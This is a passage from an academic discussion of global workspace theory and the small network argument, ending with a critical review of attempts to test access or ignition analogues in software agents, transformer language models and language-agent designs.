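Cruse and Schilling reply that if someone denies that a concept applies to reaCog, one can either revise the concept or conclude that the system falls short. For "global availability", it is better to conclude that reaCog falls short. Revising the term to mean that a system can select a representation outside its usual context would leave out distribution to many processors, which is how Gaillard and colleagues explain why ignition matters. The robot still helps clarify the concept, because its wiring separates these two properties, which the phrase "globally available"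 conflates.

### Routing and shared channels

Some models of the workspace include a stage that controls where information goes, such as the router in Zylberberg and colleagues' simulation of two competing tasks. The winning task in that simulation controls whether sensory evidence can reach the motor neurons, an effect that selection doesn't have in the plain accumulator.

Routing also differs from broadcast, because a router can send a content to one chosen destination, while a broadcast sends it to all of them. Routing to a single response would be enough for someone to press the correct button, but it would not by itself explain why the same person can also describe the stimulus, remember it and reason about it. In Cruse and Schilling's summary of the neuronal workspace, the router makes variable connections between automatic processes, while long-distance connections broadcast the content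 to many others. The simulation of two tasks mainly tests routing.

reaCog has a simple router in the switch between the body and the body model. The switch has two positions and redirects every motor command at once, whichever procedure is active. It allows the robot to imagine a movement without making it, which a plain winner-take-all network cannot do. But it cannot send a particular content to a process that would not otherwise receive it.

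A shared channel would allow this. Suppose 40 processes produce contents and 30 others might need them. Connecting each producer directly to each user takes 1,200 connections, and each connection would need a gate to control which processes receive which contents. A shared channel takes only 70 connections, 40 leading in and 30 leading out. However, two contents entering at the same time would mix, as the two positions did at the beginning of this section. A winner-take-all network can prevent this by opening only one of the 40 entrances.

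Gates on the 30 exits would add routing. The system broadcasts when all the gates are open and sends the content to a single user when only one is. If the task determined which few gates opened, the same content could lead to speech on one occasion and to a movement on another. Dehaene requires a system to route information flexibly among its modules, which takes this kind of control in addition to competition.

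If all the exits stay closed, the winner can remain active without affecting the 30 users, much as with the gate that Marx and colleagues suggested for binocular rivalry. Recordings from the competing units alone therefore could not show whether a content had gained access. An experimenter would also have to measure whether the users' behaviour changed when a different content won.

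## The objection that the conditions are met by too small a network

The two-unit network meets the four access conditions, but an electronics student could build it from a handful of parts, and few people would call it conscious. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) make a general form of this objection in *Consciousness & the small network argument*. They claim that for each model of consciousness they consider, a tiny network fits the model's description but is not conscious.

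The argument has three premises:

1. Any system that meets a certain condition is conscious.
2. A certain very small network meets that condition.
3. That network is not conscious.

Herzog and colleagues think the small network meets the condition but isn't conscious, so they conclude that the condition is not sufficient for consciousness. Anyone who still thinks it is sufficient has to show that the network doesn't meet the condition, or accept that the network is conscious.

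Herzog and colleagues give an example for each kind of theory. If recurrence is enough for consciousness, two neurons that excite each other are conscious. If synchronised firing is enough, three connected neurons that fire together are conscious. If a loop between perception and action is enough, a thermostat is conscious. They describe the thermostat as a sensory neuron connected to a neuron that switches a heater on and off.

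### From seven neurons to a workspace

Herzog and colleagues' winner-take-all example has three competing neurons, each connected to three input neurons. A seventh neuron may control vigilance, which determines how closely an input must match what the network has learned. They had in mind the theories of Stephen Grossberg and John Taylor. Grossberg proposes that all conscious states are resonant states, in which expectations from memory and signals from the senses reinforce each other. Taylor proposed that winner-take-all activity becomes conscious when it lasts about as long as working memory does.

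If the second of the three competitors wins, it excites the input neurons that drove it, and they excite it in return. This loop can keep both levels active after the competition has ended. Herzog and colleagues say that seven neurons are enough for the resonant states that support learning in Grossberg's theory and for the working memory in Taylor's.

Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) extend the argument to workspace theory in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, which compares 13 theories. They think workspace theory explains the difference between seen and unseen stimuli in experiments such as masking, and offers a way to decide which systems other than humans are conscious. But they argue that two peripheral neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace would meet the theory's criteria for consciousness. The peripheral neurons compete, the winner enters the workspace,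 and the workspace sends the result back to the whole network. Since workspace theorists don't usually regard such networks as conscious, Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory lacks something crucial.

Doerig, Schurger and Herzog's criteria provoked many commentaries. In *Response to commentaries on 'hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness'* (2021), they report apparent agreement that a theory must have an "unconscious alternative", meaning that its mechanism must distinguish conscious from unconscious processing. The other criteria remained controversial. In *Hard but so valuable to define hard criteria for empirical theories* (2020), Naccache is pleased with how well the neuronal workspace, on which he has worked since 2001, meets the criteria, but he doesn't dismiss the small network argument and proposes how the theory could answer it.

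### Conditions that are only necessary

A theorist can avoid the argument by claiming only that the condition is necessary for consciousness. Grossberg can reply this way, since he claims that all conscious states are resonant and, as Herzog and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, has not claimed that all resonant states are conscious. A seven-neuron network that resonates without being conscious is therefore not a counterexample to his claim.

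Herzog and colleagues respond that such conditions are often "trivially necessary". If consciousness arises only several hundred milliseconds after a stimulus, and a single neuron loses its input much sooner, then the brain needs recurrent connections to retain the stimulus. They grant that recurrence may belong to a minimal sufficient condition, a set of conditions that together suffice with none redundant, but they ask what else belongs to the set.

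This is a fair demand, but a condition that isn't sufficient alone can still explain why two cases differ. A match needs both a strike and oxygen to light. If two matches are in the same room and only one is struck, the strike explains why only that one lights, because both have oxygen. Likewise, a person in a masking experiment who sees a digit on one trial and misses an identical digit on the next has the same memory, language and motor systems on both trials. Ignition could therefore explain why only the first digit gained access, even though ignition in a network without those systems would not produce access to anything.

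Workspace theorists often claim more than this. In Mudrik and colleagues, Dehaene calls global availability the key difference between conscious and unconscious processes, and he extends the theory to machines. He therefore has to say which of the brain's other systems a machine would need, because he can't assume a machine has them, as he can with a person.

The four access conditions may not be strictly necessary. Doerig and colleagues also discuss the "unfolding argument", which starts from the mathematical fact that a network without loops can approximate anything a recurrent network does. For example, one could divide a one-second trial of the two-unit network into 100 steps of 10 milliseconds and build a copy of both units for each step. Each copy receives the input for its step and the activity of the previous copy. The resulting 200 units contain no loops but give almost exactly the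 same output as the original network throughout the trial. No coalition in them maintains itself, so they don't meet the condition of sustained activity as stated earlier.

Doerig and colleagues think workspace theory survives the unfolding argument because broadcast doesn't require recurrence. If a system without loops can have access, as this defence implies, then self-sustaining activity is one way for a brain to make a content available, not a requirement for every system. But if loops are essential, two systems that behave identically could differ in access, even though the definition of access mentions only what a system can do with a content.

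### Adding users and content

A workspace theorist may also deny that the small network meets the theory's conditions, because it lacks broadcast. This reply works against the two-unit network, whose winner influences only itself and its rival, but it leaves open how much would have to be added for a network to have broadcast.

Suppose unit 1 of the two-unit network represents an object on the left and unit 2 an object on the right. Both send output to three other units. The first steers a wheel towards the winning object. The second lights a green lamp if unit 1 wins and a red one if unit 2 wins. The third changes very slowly, so its level records which side has won more often recently. This five-unit network has a single winner that ignites and stays active, and three processes use the winning content, for movement, signalling and memory.

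Dehaene also requires flexible routing, which three more units can provide. Each opens or closes the path to one of the users, depending on the current task. The network still has only eight units.

A small network could also broadcast detailed content. Dehaene says that even the fine details of a visual pattern should reach the whole workspace if a person attends to them. The gates described in connection with broadcast could transmit such details. If each object has a position, a hue and a size, and the winner's gate lets these three values through, three shared channels can carry them to every user. If each channel can transmit 100 distinguishable levels, a million different messages are possible.

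Neither the number of users nor the variety of contents gives workspace theory a natural cutoff for excluding small networks. Workspace theorists describe the users as many and varied but don't say how many there must be. If they required 50, an engineer could add lamps and motors until the device had 50 users, and hardly anyone would conclude that this had made it conscious.

What the users can do seems more important. Michel and Lau take this approach in *Higher-order theories do just fine* to defend a different theory, perceptual reality monitoring, which holds that a perception becomes conscious when a second mechanism classifies it as reflecting the outside world rather than imagination or noise. Doerig and colleagues had objected that any two-stage computation might count as such a mechanism. Michel and Lau reply that the mechanism must send its output to a general system for forming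 beliefs and making rational decisions. The theory therefore applies to agents that can reason generally, not to a few nodes arranged in a hierarchy.

A workspace theorist could borrow this requirement and say that broadcast must reach systems that form beliefs and reason. The eight-unit network would then fail, because nothing in it draws conclusions. But Doerig and colleagues answer repairs of this kind by pointing out that the added ingredient may matter more than the mechanism it was meant to repair, in which case the theorist has to show how much the original mechanism still explains.

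For workspace theory, how much general reasoning explains depends on the comparison. It would explain most of the difference between a person and the eight-unit network, but little of the difference between a seen and an unseen digit, since the person can reason on both trials.

### Size and complexity

According to Doerig and colleagues, Taylor answered the original argument by saying that full consciousness occurs only in networks with many neurons. Herzog and colleagues had already discussed this idea. They imagined a line of 10 billion neurons, each connected only to its two neighbours, and saw no reason why it would be more capable of consciousness than a line of three.

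The example shows that size alone is not enough, but Taylor can accept that. He could say that consciousness requires both size and the right kind of competition, which a long line of neurons lacks. A better counterexample would be large and also meet the theory's other conditions. One could replace each unit of the two-unit network with a billion neurons that all receive the same input and do the same thing. The new network would have two billion neurons and a single active coalition, but would do nothing that the original could not. Doerig and colleagues similarly say that millions of neurons that all do the same thing behave like one.

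The example also shows that counting units in a model can be misleading. Each unit of the leaky competing accumulator stands for a population of neurons, so a two-unit model may be a simplified description of a very large network. A device with just two components would not necessarily have every property of the brain that the model describes.

Some workspace theorists don't think a human-sized brain is necessary. Mudrik and colleagues say that the basic mechanisms of conscious access are the same in humans and other species, and give crows as an example. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, argues that Colin Klein and Andrew Barron's views on insect consciousness can be reconciled with the core claims of global workspace theory. If he is right, a much smaller brain than ours may contain a workspace. But an insect has far more neurons than the networks in the small network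 argument, and it has a body to control, so a workspace theorist can accept Shanahan's position without attributing consciousness to seven neurons.

Complexity is a more promising criterion than size because it depends on how the neurons are organised. In 1998, Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed measuring it by looking for a group of neurons that interact strongly with one another but only weakly with the rest, and that have many possible states. Herzog and colleagues reply with a network of nine neurons in three groups of three, with the groups very weakly connected to one another. Each neuron has many possible states, each labelled by a string of bits, and the neurons in a group reach the same state one bit at a time, by majority vote. The first vote takes 100 milliseconds and each later vote takes half as long as the one before, so any number of votes takes less than 200 milliseconds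 in total.

With five bits, each neuron has 32 states and the last vote takes about 6 milliseconds. With ten bits, each has 1,024 states and the last vote takes 0.2 milliseconds, which is shorter than a single nerve impulse, so real neurons could not carry out this scheme for an arbitrary number of bits. The example still counts against a purely mathematical criterion, because an artificial device could have units that fast, but it doesn't show that nine biological neurons can be as complex as a brain.

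Herzog and colleagues also consider attention and cognition as additional conditions. A small network can have attention if one extra input favours a competitor, like the background input that helped a self-exciting unit to ignite. As for cognition, a pocket calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most people, presumably without consciousness. They also cite experiments suggesting that attention and cognition can occur without consciousness in people.

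The calculator is a weak counterexample to Michel and Lau's requirement. It produces correct results in one domain, but it has no beliefs for those results to change and no decisions to make. Herzog and colleagues add that a universal computer could do the same job with a program of only a few lines. A universal computer can in principle carry out any computation, but only with a suitable program and enough memory, so a small processor with a very large program isn't a small system in the sense the argument needs.

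Doerig and colleagues think that adding to a theory leads to a dilemma. If theorists specify a mechanism precisely, somebody can usually build a small version of it. If they leave it vague, for example by requiring "thought" without defining it, nobody can tell which animals or machines have it. The dilemma does apply to general reasoning, since no workspace theorist has given a precise test for it. But a precise description doesn't always permit a small version. Someone could specify exactly which tasks a system must be able to learn, and perhaps no small network could learn them all.

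### A little consciousness

Other theorists accept that the small networks are conscious. According to Tononi and Koch (2015), integrated information theory predicts that consciousness comes in degrees and can occur in some very simple systems. It also predicts that networks without loops are never conscious, however complex they are. Herzog and colleagues attribute a similar position to Lamme, on which each small network has an "almost vanishing" consciousness.

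In what they call the large network argument, Doerig and colleagues object that it is unclear what happens when such networks are combined. Suppose two three-neuron networks are each slightly conscious, and someone connects them. They might merge into one conscious system, remain two, or produce further consciousnesses in the new combinations of neurons. A brain contains a vast number of small networks, so the theory has to explain why each of us seems to have one consciousness instead of billions.

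Cruse and Schilling's six-legged walking robot illustrates the problem. If the competition between swinging and pushing in each leg were enough for a little consciousness, the robot would have at least six consciousnesses even before its planning system became active.

Under integrated information theory's rule for overlapping systems, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious. Doerig and colleagues consider this rule too imprecise and the choice of measure partly arbitrary. Workspace theory identifies consciousness with global availability, so it would need a different rule. Its proponents can say that the leg contests stay unconscious because their results remain local.

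"Global" then needs a definition that doesn't depend on where the system's boundary lies. The two naming units in the Stroop simulation can compete unconsciously. Suppose someone removed them from the network and kept them running on their own. The winner would now reach the whole system, because the system would consist only of those two units. If "global" meant only "reaching the whole system", removing the rest of the network would have made an unconscious contest conscious. A workspace theorist can avoid this absurd result by requiring that the winner reach particular capacities, such as memory, language and reasoning.

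The idea of an almost vanishing consciousness also fits workspace theory poorly. In that theory, a content either ignites or fails to, and the winner in the two-unit network reaches 0.993, as close to full activity as the winner in a much larger network of the same units. Ignition in the small workspace is therefore complete, so if it has only a little consciousness, that must be because it has few contents or few users.

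### How anyone could know that the network isn't conscious

Herzog and colleagues say only that one would not like to attribute consciousness to seven neurons, and they offer no measurement to show that the neurons lack it. Many people share their reluctance, but reactions to unfamiliar systems are not obviously a reliable guide to which systems are conscious.

This weakness is awkward for Doerig and colleagues, who want to study consciousness purely empirically. They object that no experimental data could support theorists who accept that small networks are conscious, since nobody can contrast conscious with unconscious processing in such a network. But the same lack of data makes it impossible to confirm that the networks are unconscious. They say that a mechanism is not sufficient for consciousness if it predicts consciousness where there is none, and they have no way to observe its absence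 in a seven-neuron network.

The blog post *Hard criteria for theories of consciousness?* (2020) remarks that the science of consciousness is ultimately the study of report. Even experiments that don't ask for a report rely on behaviour or brain activity that earlier studies associated with reports. By this standard, if a network has no means of reporting, its lack of reports is not evidence for or against its being conscious. *The hard problem makes the easy problems hard* (2021), one of the published replies to Doerig and colleagues, argues that researchers cannot collect data on consciousness without taking a stance, openly or not, on the hard problem, the question of why physical processes come with experience.

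Doerig and colleagues could answer that every science must start from some clear cases. If a theory implied that a thermostat was in pain, most people would doubt the theory before they changed their minds about thermostats. This is reasonable, but the argument then depends on weighing one judgement against another. A theory with enough support from human experiments could outweigh an intuition about seven neurons, just as evidence in physics has outweighed many intuitions about space and time.

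However, a workspace theorist can't easily dismiss the claim that the small network is unconscious as a mere intuition, because it follows from workspace theory. The classification of unconscious information in Mudrik and colleagues includes information in regions disconnected from the workspace. Such a region might contain competing units that excite themselves and whose winner lasts for several seconds. According to the theory, the winner is unconscious as long as it stays cut off from the workspace. Workspace theory therefore already implies that competition, ignition and sustained activity are not sufficient for consciousness.

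### When the question is about access

The argument changes if "conscious" means access-conscious. One can examine a network's connections to find out whether a content is available for report, reasoning and the control of action, even if it may be impossible to observe whether the network experiences anything.

| Network | Four access conditions | Several users | Routing by task | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
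| Two competing units | yes | no | no | no |
| With wheel, lamp and memory | yes | yes | no | no |
| With three gates added | yes | yes | yes | no |

The two-unit network clearly lacks access, because nothing uses its winner. Here the small network argument shows, without relying on intuition, that the four access conditions are not sufficient for access.

The other two networks are harder to classify. A functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, might say that they have minimal access, because the content "left" guides the wheel, appears in the lamp and changes the memory. On this view, access is a matter of degree, and a device that uses content in three ways has much less of it than people do. Accepting minimal access is much less strange than accepting minimal experience, because it means only that some information is available for a few purposes, which anyone can verify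 from the wiring.

A critic can reply that none of these uses is the kind Block's definition requires. The lamp turns green when unit 1 wins, but the network can't withhold the signal, doubt it or answer a question about it. The wheel turns towards the object, but the network has no aim that the turn could help or hinder. To have access, a system would need to be an agent that reports what it takes to be true and reasons from it to decide what to do. Michel and Lau's requirement of a general system for beliefs and decisions is similar, although they meant it as part of a theory of experience.

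The argument about the four conditions doesn't depend on settling these borderline cases, but the critic uses the term "access" more accurately, because a functionalist who drops reasoning and rational control has redefined it. Still, the critic should accept that access comes in degrees too. Block allows access-conscious states in chimpanzees, which reason about fewer things than people do, so the required reasoning can't be as general as human reasoning.

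In *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, Herzog and Doerig respond to a later proposal by Stephen Fleming and Matthias Michel, which links consciousness to more demanding functions, including reality monitoring and the use of internal models. They object that these functions, too, can exist without consciousness, and that consciousness may then be epiphenomenal (have no effects). This is a serious objection to a theory of experience, but it has much less force against a theory of access. If access consists in a content being available for certain uses, a system with all of that availability has access.

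Dehaene can't fully protect his theory with this distinction, because he says the theory aims to explain both conscious processing and what a person experiences at a given moment. If he granted that the network with three gates had access, he would have to explain why it didn't also have experience, or accept that it did. He therefore has more reason than most functionalists to set demanding requirements for access.

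Dehaene also can't exclude small networks on the grounds that they don't represent themselves. With Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider, he distinguishes conscious access (C1) from a system's ability to represent itself (C2). They treat these as different dimensions of consciousness, so a network without C2 might still have C1. His best defence is his claim that broadcast in C1 allows otherwise separate processes to share and flexibly recombine information. The eight-unit network can redirect its content, but it can't combine "left" with any other information to form a new thought or plan.

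### Models that are too simple to explain much

A separate complaint is that small winner-take-all models explain too little, whether or not they are conscious. They may fit the timing of people's responses, but they leave out most of what people perceive, the context they perceive it in and how they learned to perceive it.

These models specify content mainly by labeling their units. If unit 1 represents a face and unit 2 a house, the labels could be swapped, or replaced with "left" and "right", without changing the equations. The model can predict which unit will win and when, but it can't explain why seeing a face differs from seeing a house, or what a person who has seen a face can do next.

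Doerig and colleagues describe a study by Thomas Otto and colleagues in which masking made an element invisible, but people still perceived some of its features as belonging to elements that appeared later and in different places. The masked element lost the competition as a whole, but parts of its content survived in the winner. A model with one unit per element can't represent this result, because silencing the unit removes everything it represents.

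An accumulator also has trouble explaining how a second mask, or a magnetic pulse to the brain, can make a masked target visible again. Doerig and colleagues conclude from such cases that unconscious processing must continue for some time after the first mask, and they cite evidence that features can combine unconsciously for as long as 420 to 450 milliseconds. In an accumulator, the target's trace would disappear far too soon. Suppose the target's unit is at 0.3 when its input stops, and the mask's unit is already at 1. With β = 2, k = 1 and a time constant of 100 milliseconds, the target's activity reaches zero after 14 milliseconds. If a second mask then suppressed the first, no target activity would be left to recover. A modeller could add a buffer that stores the target, but then the buffer would explain the recovery instead of the competition.

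The two-unit network also can't learn. Its self-excitation and inhibition have fixed strengths, chosen here to satisfy the access conditions. This objection applies less to the workspace simulation of the Stroop task, which reaches a new pattern of activity when the reward rule changes. It also applies less to Herzog and colleagues' own example, because seven neurons can learn in Grossberg's theory. So learning doesn't require a large network, but a model without learning can't explain why a particular coalition exists.

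Fitting one experiment does little to support a theory of consciousness. Doerig and colleagues give the example of a six-neuron model of binocular rivalry, which they say is not a model of consciousness. They want a single principle that covers rivalry, masking, sleep and the other cases. The accumulator could reproduce an attentional blink of about half a second only with a time constant of 600 milliseconds, which would be far too slow for many simple choices. If each experiment needs its own constants, the equation may do little more than conveniently describe each set of results.

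A simple network can still be useful as an explanation. *Criteria for empirical theories of consciousness should focus on the explanatory power* (2021) argues for criteria based on how well a mechanism explains, rather than on whether two systems perform the same functions. By that standard, a self-exciting unit can be a good explanation of why a slightly stronger stimulus produces a sudden jump in activity. A simulation of every neuron in the brain might reproduce the jump without making its cause clear. However, the self-exciting unit explains only this one step, not access in general.

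Herzog and Doerig think that current theories of consciousness try to explain too much with a few factors. Doerig and colleagues compare consciousness to life. Biologists explain the difference between living and non-living things through many processes together, such as reproduction and the regulation of the body's internal state, and they have no separate "theory of life". If access is similar, winner-take-all competition might be one component of it, as a cell membrane is one component of life.

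Cruse and Schilling cite the abilities of small networks in support of their own view. They see in their simple robot controller several properties that psychologists associate with complex minds, and infer that these functions need less machinery than people had supposed. Herzog and colleagues also observe that small networks can do surprisingly much, but infer that the functions in question are not enough for consciousness. Both inferences can be correct. A small network may show how a brain could select and test an action, even if access to the result requires further systems that can report it and reason from it.

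## Tests in artificial agents and language models

The eight-unit network in the small network argument delivers its winner to only three users. *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (Blum and Blum, 2022) describes the Conscious Turing Machine, which delivers every winning content to more than ten million processors. A version of the paper appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *PNAS*. The machine is named after Alan Turing's simple mathematical model of a computer, and like Turing, Blum and Blum define their machine mathematically instead of building it.

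### A tournament for one broadcast slot

The processors work in parallel, each with its own memory and expertise. At each tick of a clock, about ten times a second, every processor submits a "chunk", a short message with a weight. The weight is a positive or negative number that shows the importance the processor assigns to the message. The chunks then enter a knockout tournament.

1. Each chunk starts at the bottom of a branching tree, next to one rival.
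2. Wherever two branches meet, a random draw decides which chunk moves up. If their scores are 4 and 1, the first has a chance of 4/5.
3. The winner keeps its message and weight. It also has an intensity, which starts as the size of its weight, and it adds the loser's intensity to its own.
4. One chunk reaches the top and enters a short-term memory that has room for exactly one.
5. At the next tick, the memory sends this chunk to all the processors. Blum and Blum define conscious awareness in the machine as their receiving it.

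Suppose four chunks have intensities of 4, 1, 3 and 2, and the draws use intensity as the score. The first chunk has a 4/5 chance of beating its neighbour. It then has an intensity of 5, as does the winner of the other pair, so its overall chance is 4/5 × 1/2, or 4/10, which is its share of the total intensity. Blum and Blum prove that the same holds for every additive score, where the winner's new score is the sum of the two old ones. A chunk's chance of winning then doesn't depend on its processor's position under the tree.

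Other scores can make chunks with large weights lose to chunks with small ones. If the machine used the absolute value of the sum of the signed weights as the score, the weights of neighbouring chunks with 100 and −100 would cancel. Whichever of the two won the first draw would then have a score of zero and lose the next, even to a chunk with a weight of 1.

With ten million processors, a chunk needs about 23 rounds, or 2.3 seconds, to reach the top. Blum and Blum compare this with the time people take to become aware of decisions they have made unconsciously. It is far too slow for perception, since the signs of access appeared after about 0.3 seconds in Sergent and colleagues' experiment. Letting ten branches meet at each point would cut the delay to 0.7 seconds. (A new tournament starts at every tick, so the machine still broadcasts ten contents a second.)

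On each trial, the machine either broadcasts a stimulus or does not, so a record of the broadcasts alone would show two distinct groups of trials, as Sergent and colleagues found in people. But the machine has no ignition, because a slightly stronger stimulus is only slightly more likely to win. If the other chunks have a total intensity of 100, a chunk with an intensity of 10 wins 9 per cent of the time, one with 20 wins 17 per cent, and one with 100 wins half the time. Raising a chunk's chance of winning from 10 to 90 per cent takes an 81-fold increase in intensity. The machine also has no threshold, since even the weakest chunk can win.

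The tournament produces a single winner by discarding the losers, whereas the first access condition requires active coalitions to inhibit one another. The winner also doesn't sustain itself, since it occupies the memory for one tick and has to win ten tournaments in a row to stay there for a second. A chunk with half the total intensity would manage this about once in a thousand attempts. Blum and Blum point out that processors can keep a thought going by resubmitting what they receive, but each resubmitted chunk has to compete through the whole tree again.

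Blum and Blum say that the tournament and broadcast correspond only roughly to ignition, which they consider more subtle and complicated. They see a closer parallel to ignition in "links", direct channels that form between two processors when one has often found the other's answers useful. After a broadcast, linked processors can exchange more chunks about the content, which reinforces awareness of it. This resembles reverberation, but it happens after the content has reached every processor, whereas in the neuronal workspace ignition is how a content becomes available. The machine also starts without links, so by Blum and Blum's definition it can be consciously aware before it has anything like ignition.

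### Removing an agent's workspace

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, built simple software agents and removed parts of them more precisely than researchers can in a brain. The paper is a preprint with no record of peer review. Phua says that the agents are not conscious and that the paper's claims are only about access.

The agents move around a small grid. The one modelled on workspace theory has a recurrent network and a workspace of four slots, each holding 16 numbers. New information goes into the first empty slot, or overwrites the first slot if all four are full. A decision network reads all the slots together and chooses the next action. Phua trained 20 copies to imitate a program that solves the task perfectly.

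In each episode the agent briefly sees two cues, a colour and a type of object. It must remember both while it moves around and report each when prompted. Phua arranged the connections so that information about the cues could reach the decision network only through the workspace, then tested the trained agents with four, two or no slots.

| Measure | Four slots | Two slots | No slots |
|---|---|---|---|
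| Episodes with both cues reported correctly | 99.5% | 28.1% | 0% |
| Correct decisions in the reporting periods | 89.2% | 19.6% | 14.1% |
| Ignition sharpness | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Global broadcast index | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0 by definition |

An agent that guessed among its seven possible actions would make the correct decision 14.3 per cent of the time. (Nobody can get both reports right more often than the average report, so the first two rows must count decisions differently.)

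The agents failed with no slots because the wiring gave the cues no other route to the decision network. Agents built without a workspace did little better than guessing for the same reason. The result with two slots is more interesting, since two slots could in principle hold two cues. But Phua removed the slots after training, so the drop may reflect both the smaller capacity and the loss of inputs the decision network had learned to use.

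Ignition sharpness is the steepest rise over time in the workspace's total activity. Writing to an empty slot raises this total at once in any memory, whether or not the activity amplifies itself. The uncertainty ranges for four slots (0.06 to 0.26) and two slots (0.02 to 0.10) also overlap. Researchers could instead test for ignition by making the cue gradually fainter and checking whether the workspace's response suddenly disappears.

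More seriously, the maximum of the broadcast index depends on the number of slots. The index measures how evenly each slot's resemblance is spread over the other slots. With four slots, it can't exceed 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. With two, each slot has only one other slot to resemble, so the index is zero whatever the agent does. Phua's values, 0.66 with four slots and 0.03 with two, are almost exactly these limits, so the fall comes from the formula. The index also doesn't measure delivery to many users, and the decision network is the only user of this agent's workspace.

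In a smaller test with five copies, Phua tried to read the cue from the agent's internal activity during the delay. This worked almost perfectly with one to four slots and failed with none. Phua calls the difference "ignition-analogous" but does not claim to have found a precise threshold. A simple memory store with no ignition would show the same difference, because it needs only one slot to hold a cue.

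Distracting stimuli after the cue eventually displaced it, sooner with two slots than with four. Phua compares this to masking. But in the agent, later items overwrite a cue already stored in the workspace, whereas in workspace theory a mask can stop a stimulus from triggering ignition at all.

Noise with a standard deviation of only about 4 per cent of the slots' normal variation cut the agents' accuracy from 100 to 75 per cent. The agents were this sensitive because their slots only store numbers and, unlike self-exciting units, have nothing to pull a disturbed value back to where it was. Agents with an additional module for monitoring themselves withstood noise more than ten times as strong, even with the module switched off, so Phua does not credit the module alone.

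Phua acknowledges that the slots fill in a fixed order, so the experiment tests capacity and sharing without any competition for access. It therefore can't show whether winner-take-all competition meets workspace theory's conditions.

### Layers in place of time

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the representation of the text, and nothing returns to an earlier layer during the pass. When the model writes, it adds each new word to its input and starts another pass, but this loop runs outside the stack. Ignition requires activity to reverberate, which it can't do within a pass. In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) looks for something similar to ignition by treating the order of the layers as a substitute for time. This paper, too, is a preprint with no record of peer review.

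Rahbar weakened the input by blanking out a proportion of its words. At each layer, a simple classifier (a "probe") then predicted some property of the sentence, such as whether it was grammatical. The Ignition Index is the steepness of an S-shaped curve fitted to the probes' accuracy across the layers. The higher the value, the more abruptly the property becomes readable.

The study covered 12 models ranging from 70 million to 9.2 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Nine were ordinary transformers from the GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2 families. Their attention mechanism lets the representation of one word draw directly on those of other words, which Rahbar compares to a workspace's broadcast. Two were Mamba models, which have no attention. The last, Huginn, applies the same block of layers repeatedly.

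The ordinary transformers averaged 130.0 on the index, compared with 68.7 for the Mamba models. When Rahbar shuffled the correct answers, so that the probes had nothing real to learn, the average across the 11 models tested fell from 113.1 to 11.8. The index therefore reflects information about language, not just the probes' flexibility.

But for three of the four hypotheses that Rahbar had fixed in advance, the results did not go in the predicted direction. Neither larger models nor stronger inputs consistently produced steeper curves, and several models had their steepest curves when the input was weak. In one Pythia model, the index rose much earlier in training than predicted, and in another it did not clearly change. Rahbar counts the prediction about architecture as partly confirmed, although Huginn, which was predicted to score highest because it is recurrent, scored 111.0, below the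 average for ordinary transformers.

Even the difference between transformers and Mamba is uncertain. The two Mamba models average 111.5 and 78.9, so an average over the same curves could not be as low as 68.7. The models' own scores average about 149 for the transformers and 95 for Mamba, and the smaller Mamba model scores higher than two of the nine transformers.

The high values also imply more precision than the probes can provide. According to Rahbar's formula, a curve with an index of 130 completes most of its rise within 0.03 of a layer. Since the probes read only whole layers, they can't distinguish this from a rise twice as wide. In 23 per cent of cases the fit reached its upper limit of 300. Rahbar found that excluding these cases widened the relative gap between the architectures, but the probes still can't measure the remaining steep curves precisely.

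Probe accuracy can jump from one layer to the next without competition, self-excitation or a threshold for access. Suppose a network with none of these receives two yes-or-no inputs, and a probe has to tell whether they differ. A linear probe, the kind Rahbar used, can get at most three of the four combinations right from the inputs themselves. If the next layer computes the answer, a linear probe there can get all four right.

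A steep curve thus shows at which layer some information becomes easy to read. A test for ignition would have to vary the strength of the input and measure the response at a fixed layer. Even a steep response could be graded, as the earlier examples showed. Rahbar accepts that the results concern "structural ignition analogs, not temporal ignition", and also acknowledges that a probe can find information the model never uses and that a high index is neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness.

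Huginn comes closer to a real test. The unfolding argument showed that successive layers can imitate successive moments of a recurrent network, but only if each layer applies the same rule, as Huginn's repeated block does. Huginn's index, measured across repetitions, was 234.8, but this could still mean only that a computation finishes abruptly. A researcher could disturb the representation partway through, and if it returned to its earlier course, that would be evidence of a stable state.

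### Language agents without ignition

A language agent is a language model inside a program that stores observations, beliefs and plans, usually as text, and supplies some of them to the model when the agent has to act. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) argues that if global workspace theory is true, small changes would make such agents phenomenally conscious, if they are not already. It is a preprint with no record of peer review, and it proposes a design but does not build one.

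They think workspace theory should require four things:

1. The system has modules that work in parallel.
2. The modules' representations compete to pass through a bottleneck into a workspace. Both the modules' activity and the current state of the workspace influence the result.
3. The workspace maintains and manipulates these representations and makes them more coherent.
4. The workspace broadcasts the results to enough of the modules.

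Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues designed to live in a simulated town. These agents keep everything in one long memory, so nothing has to compete to enter it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's design has separate modules for perception, for beliefs, and for desires and plans, all connected to a central workspace. Periodically, a "competition function" selects 50 items that may enter the workspace. Ten are always the most salient perceptions, and the other 40 are the beliefs, desires and plans that rank highest for importance, relevance and recency.

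Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini leave ignition off the list because they keep only the features that explain why consciousness is useful. They doubt that coherent action or efficient processing needs the particular nonlinear activation found in brains. They also reject a small fixed capacity as a requirement, arguing that a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would still be conscious, and of far more.

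If the claim is about access, leaving out ignition is reasonable. In the two-object example, ignition kept the winner's signal strong and prevented the loser's signal from distorting it. A program doesn't need ignition for this, because an item of text is either on the list or not, and copying doesn't weaken it. But much of the experimental support for the neuronal version of the theory is evidence for ignition, which doesn't apply to an agent without it.

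The design fits the four access conditions poorly. It can have 50 winners, it selects them by ranking instead of inhibition, and they stay because the program stores them. The reserved places also make the competition unlike Dehaene and Changeux's, in which a train of thought can block an outside stimulus. In the language agent, ten perceptions always get through the competition function, even when the agent is following a plan.

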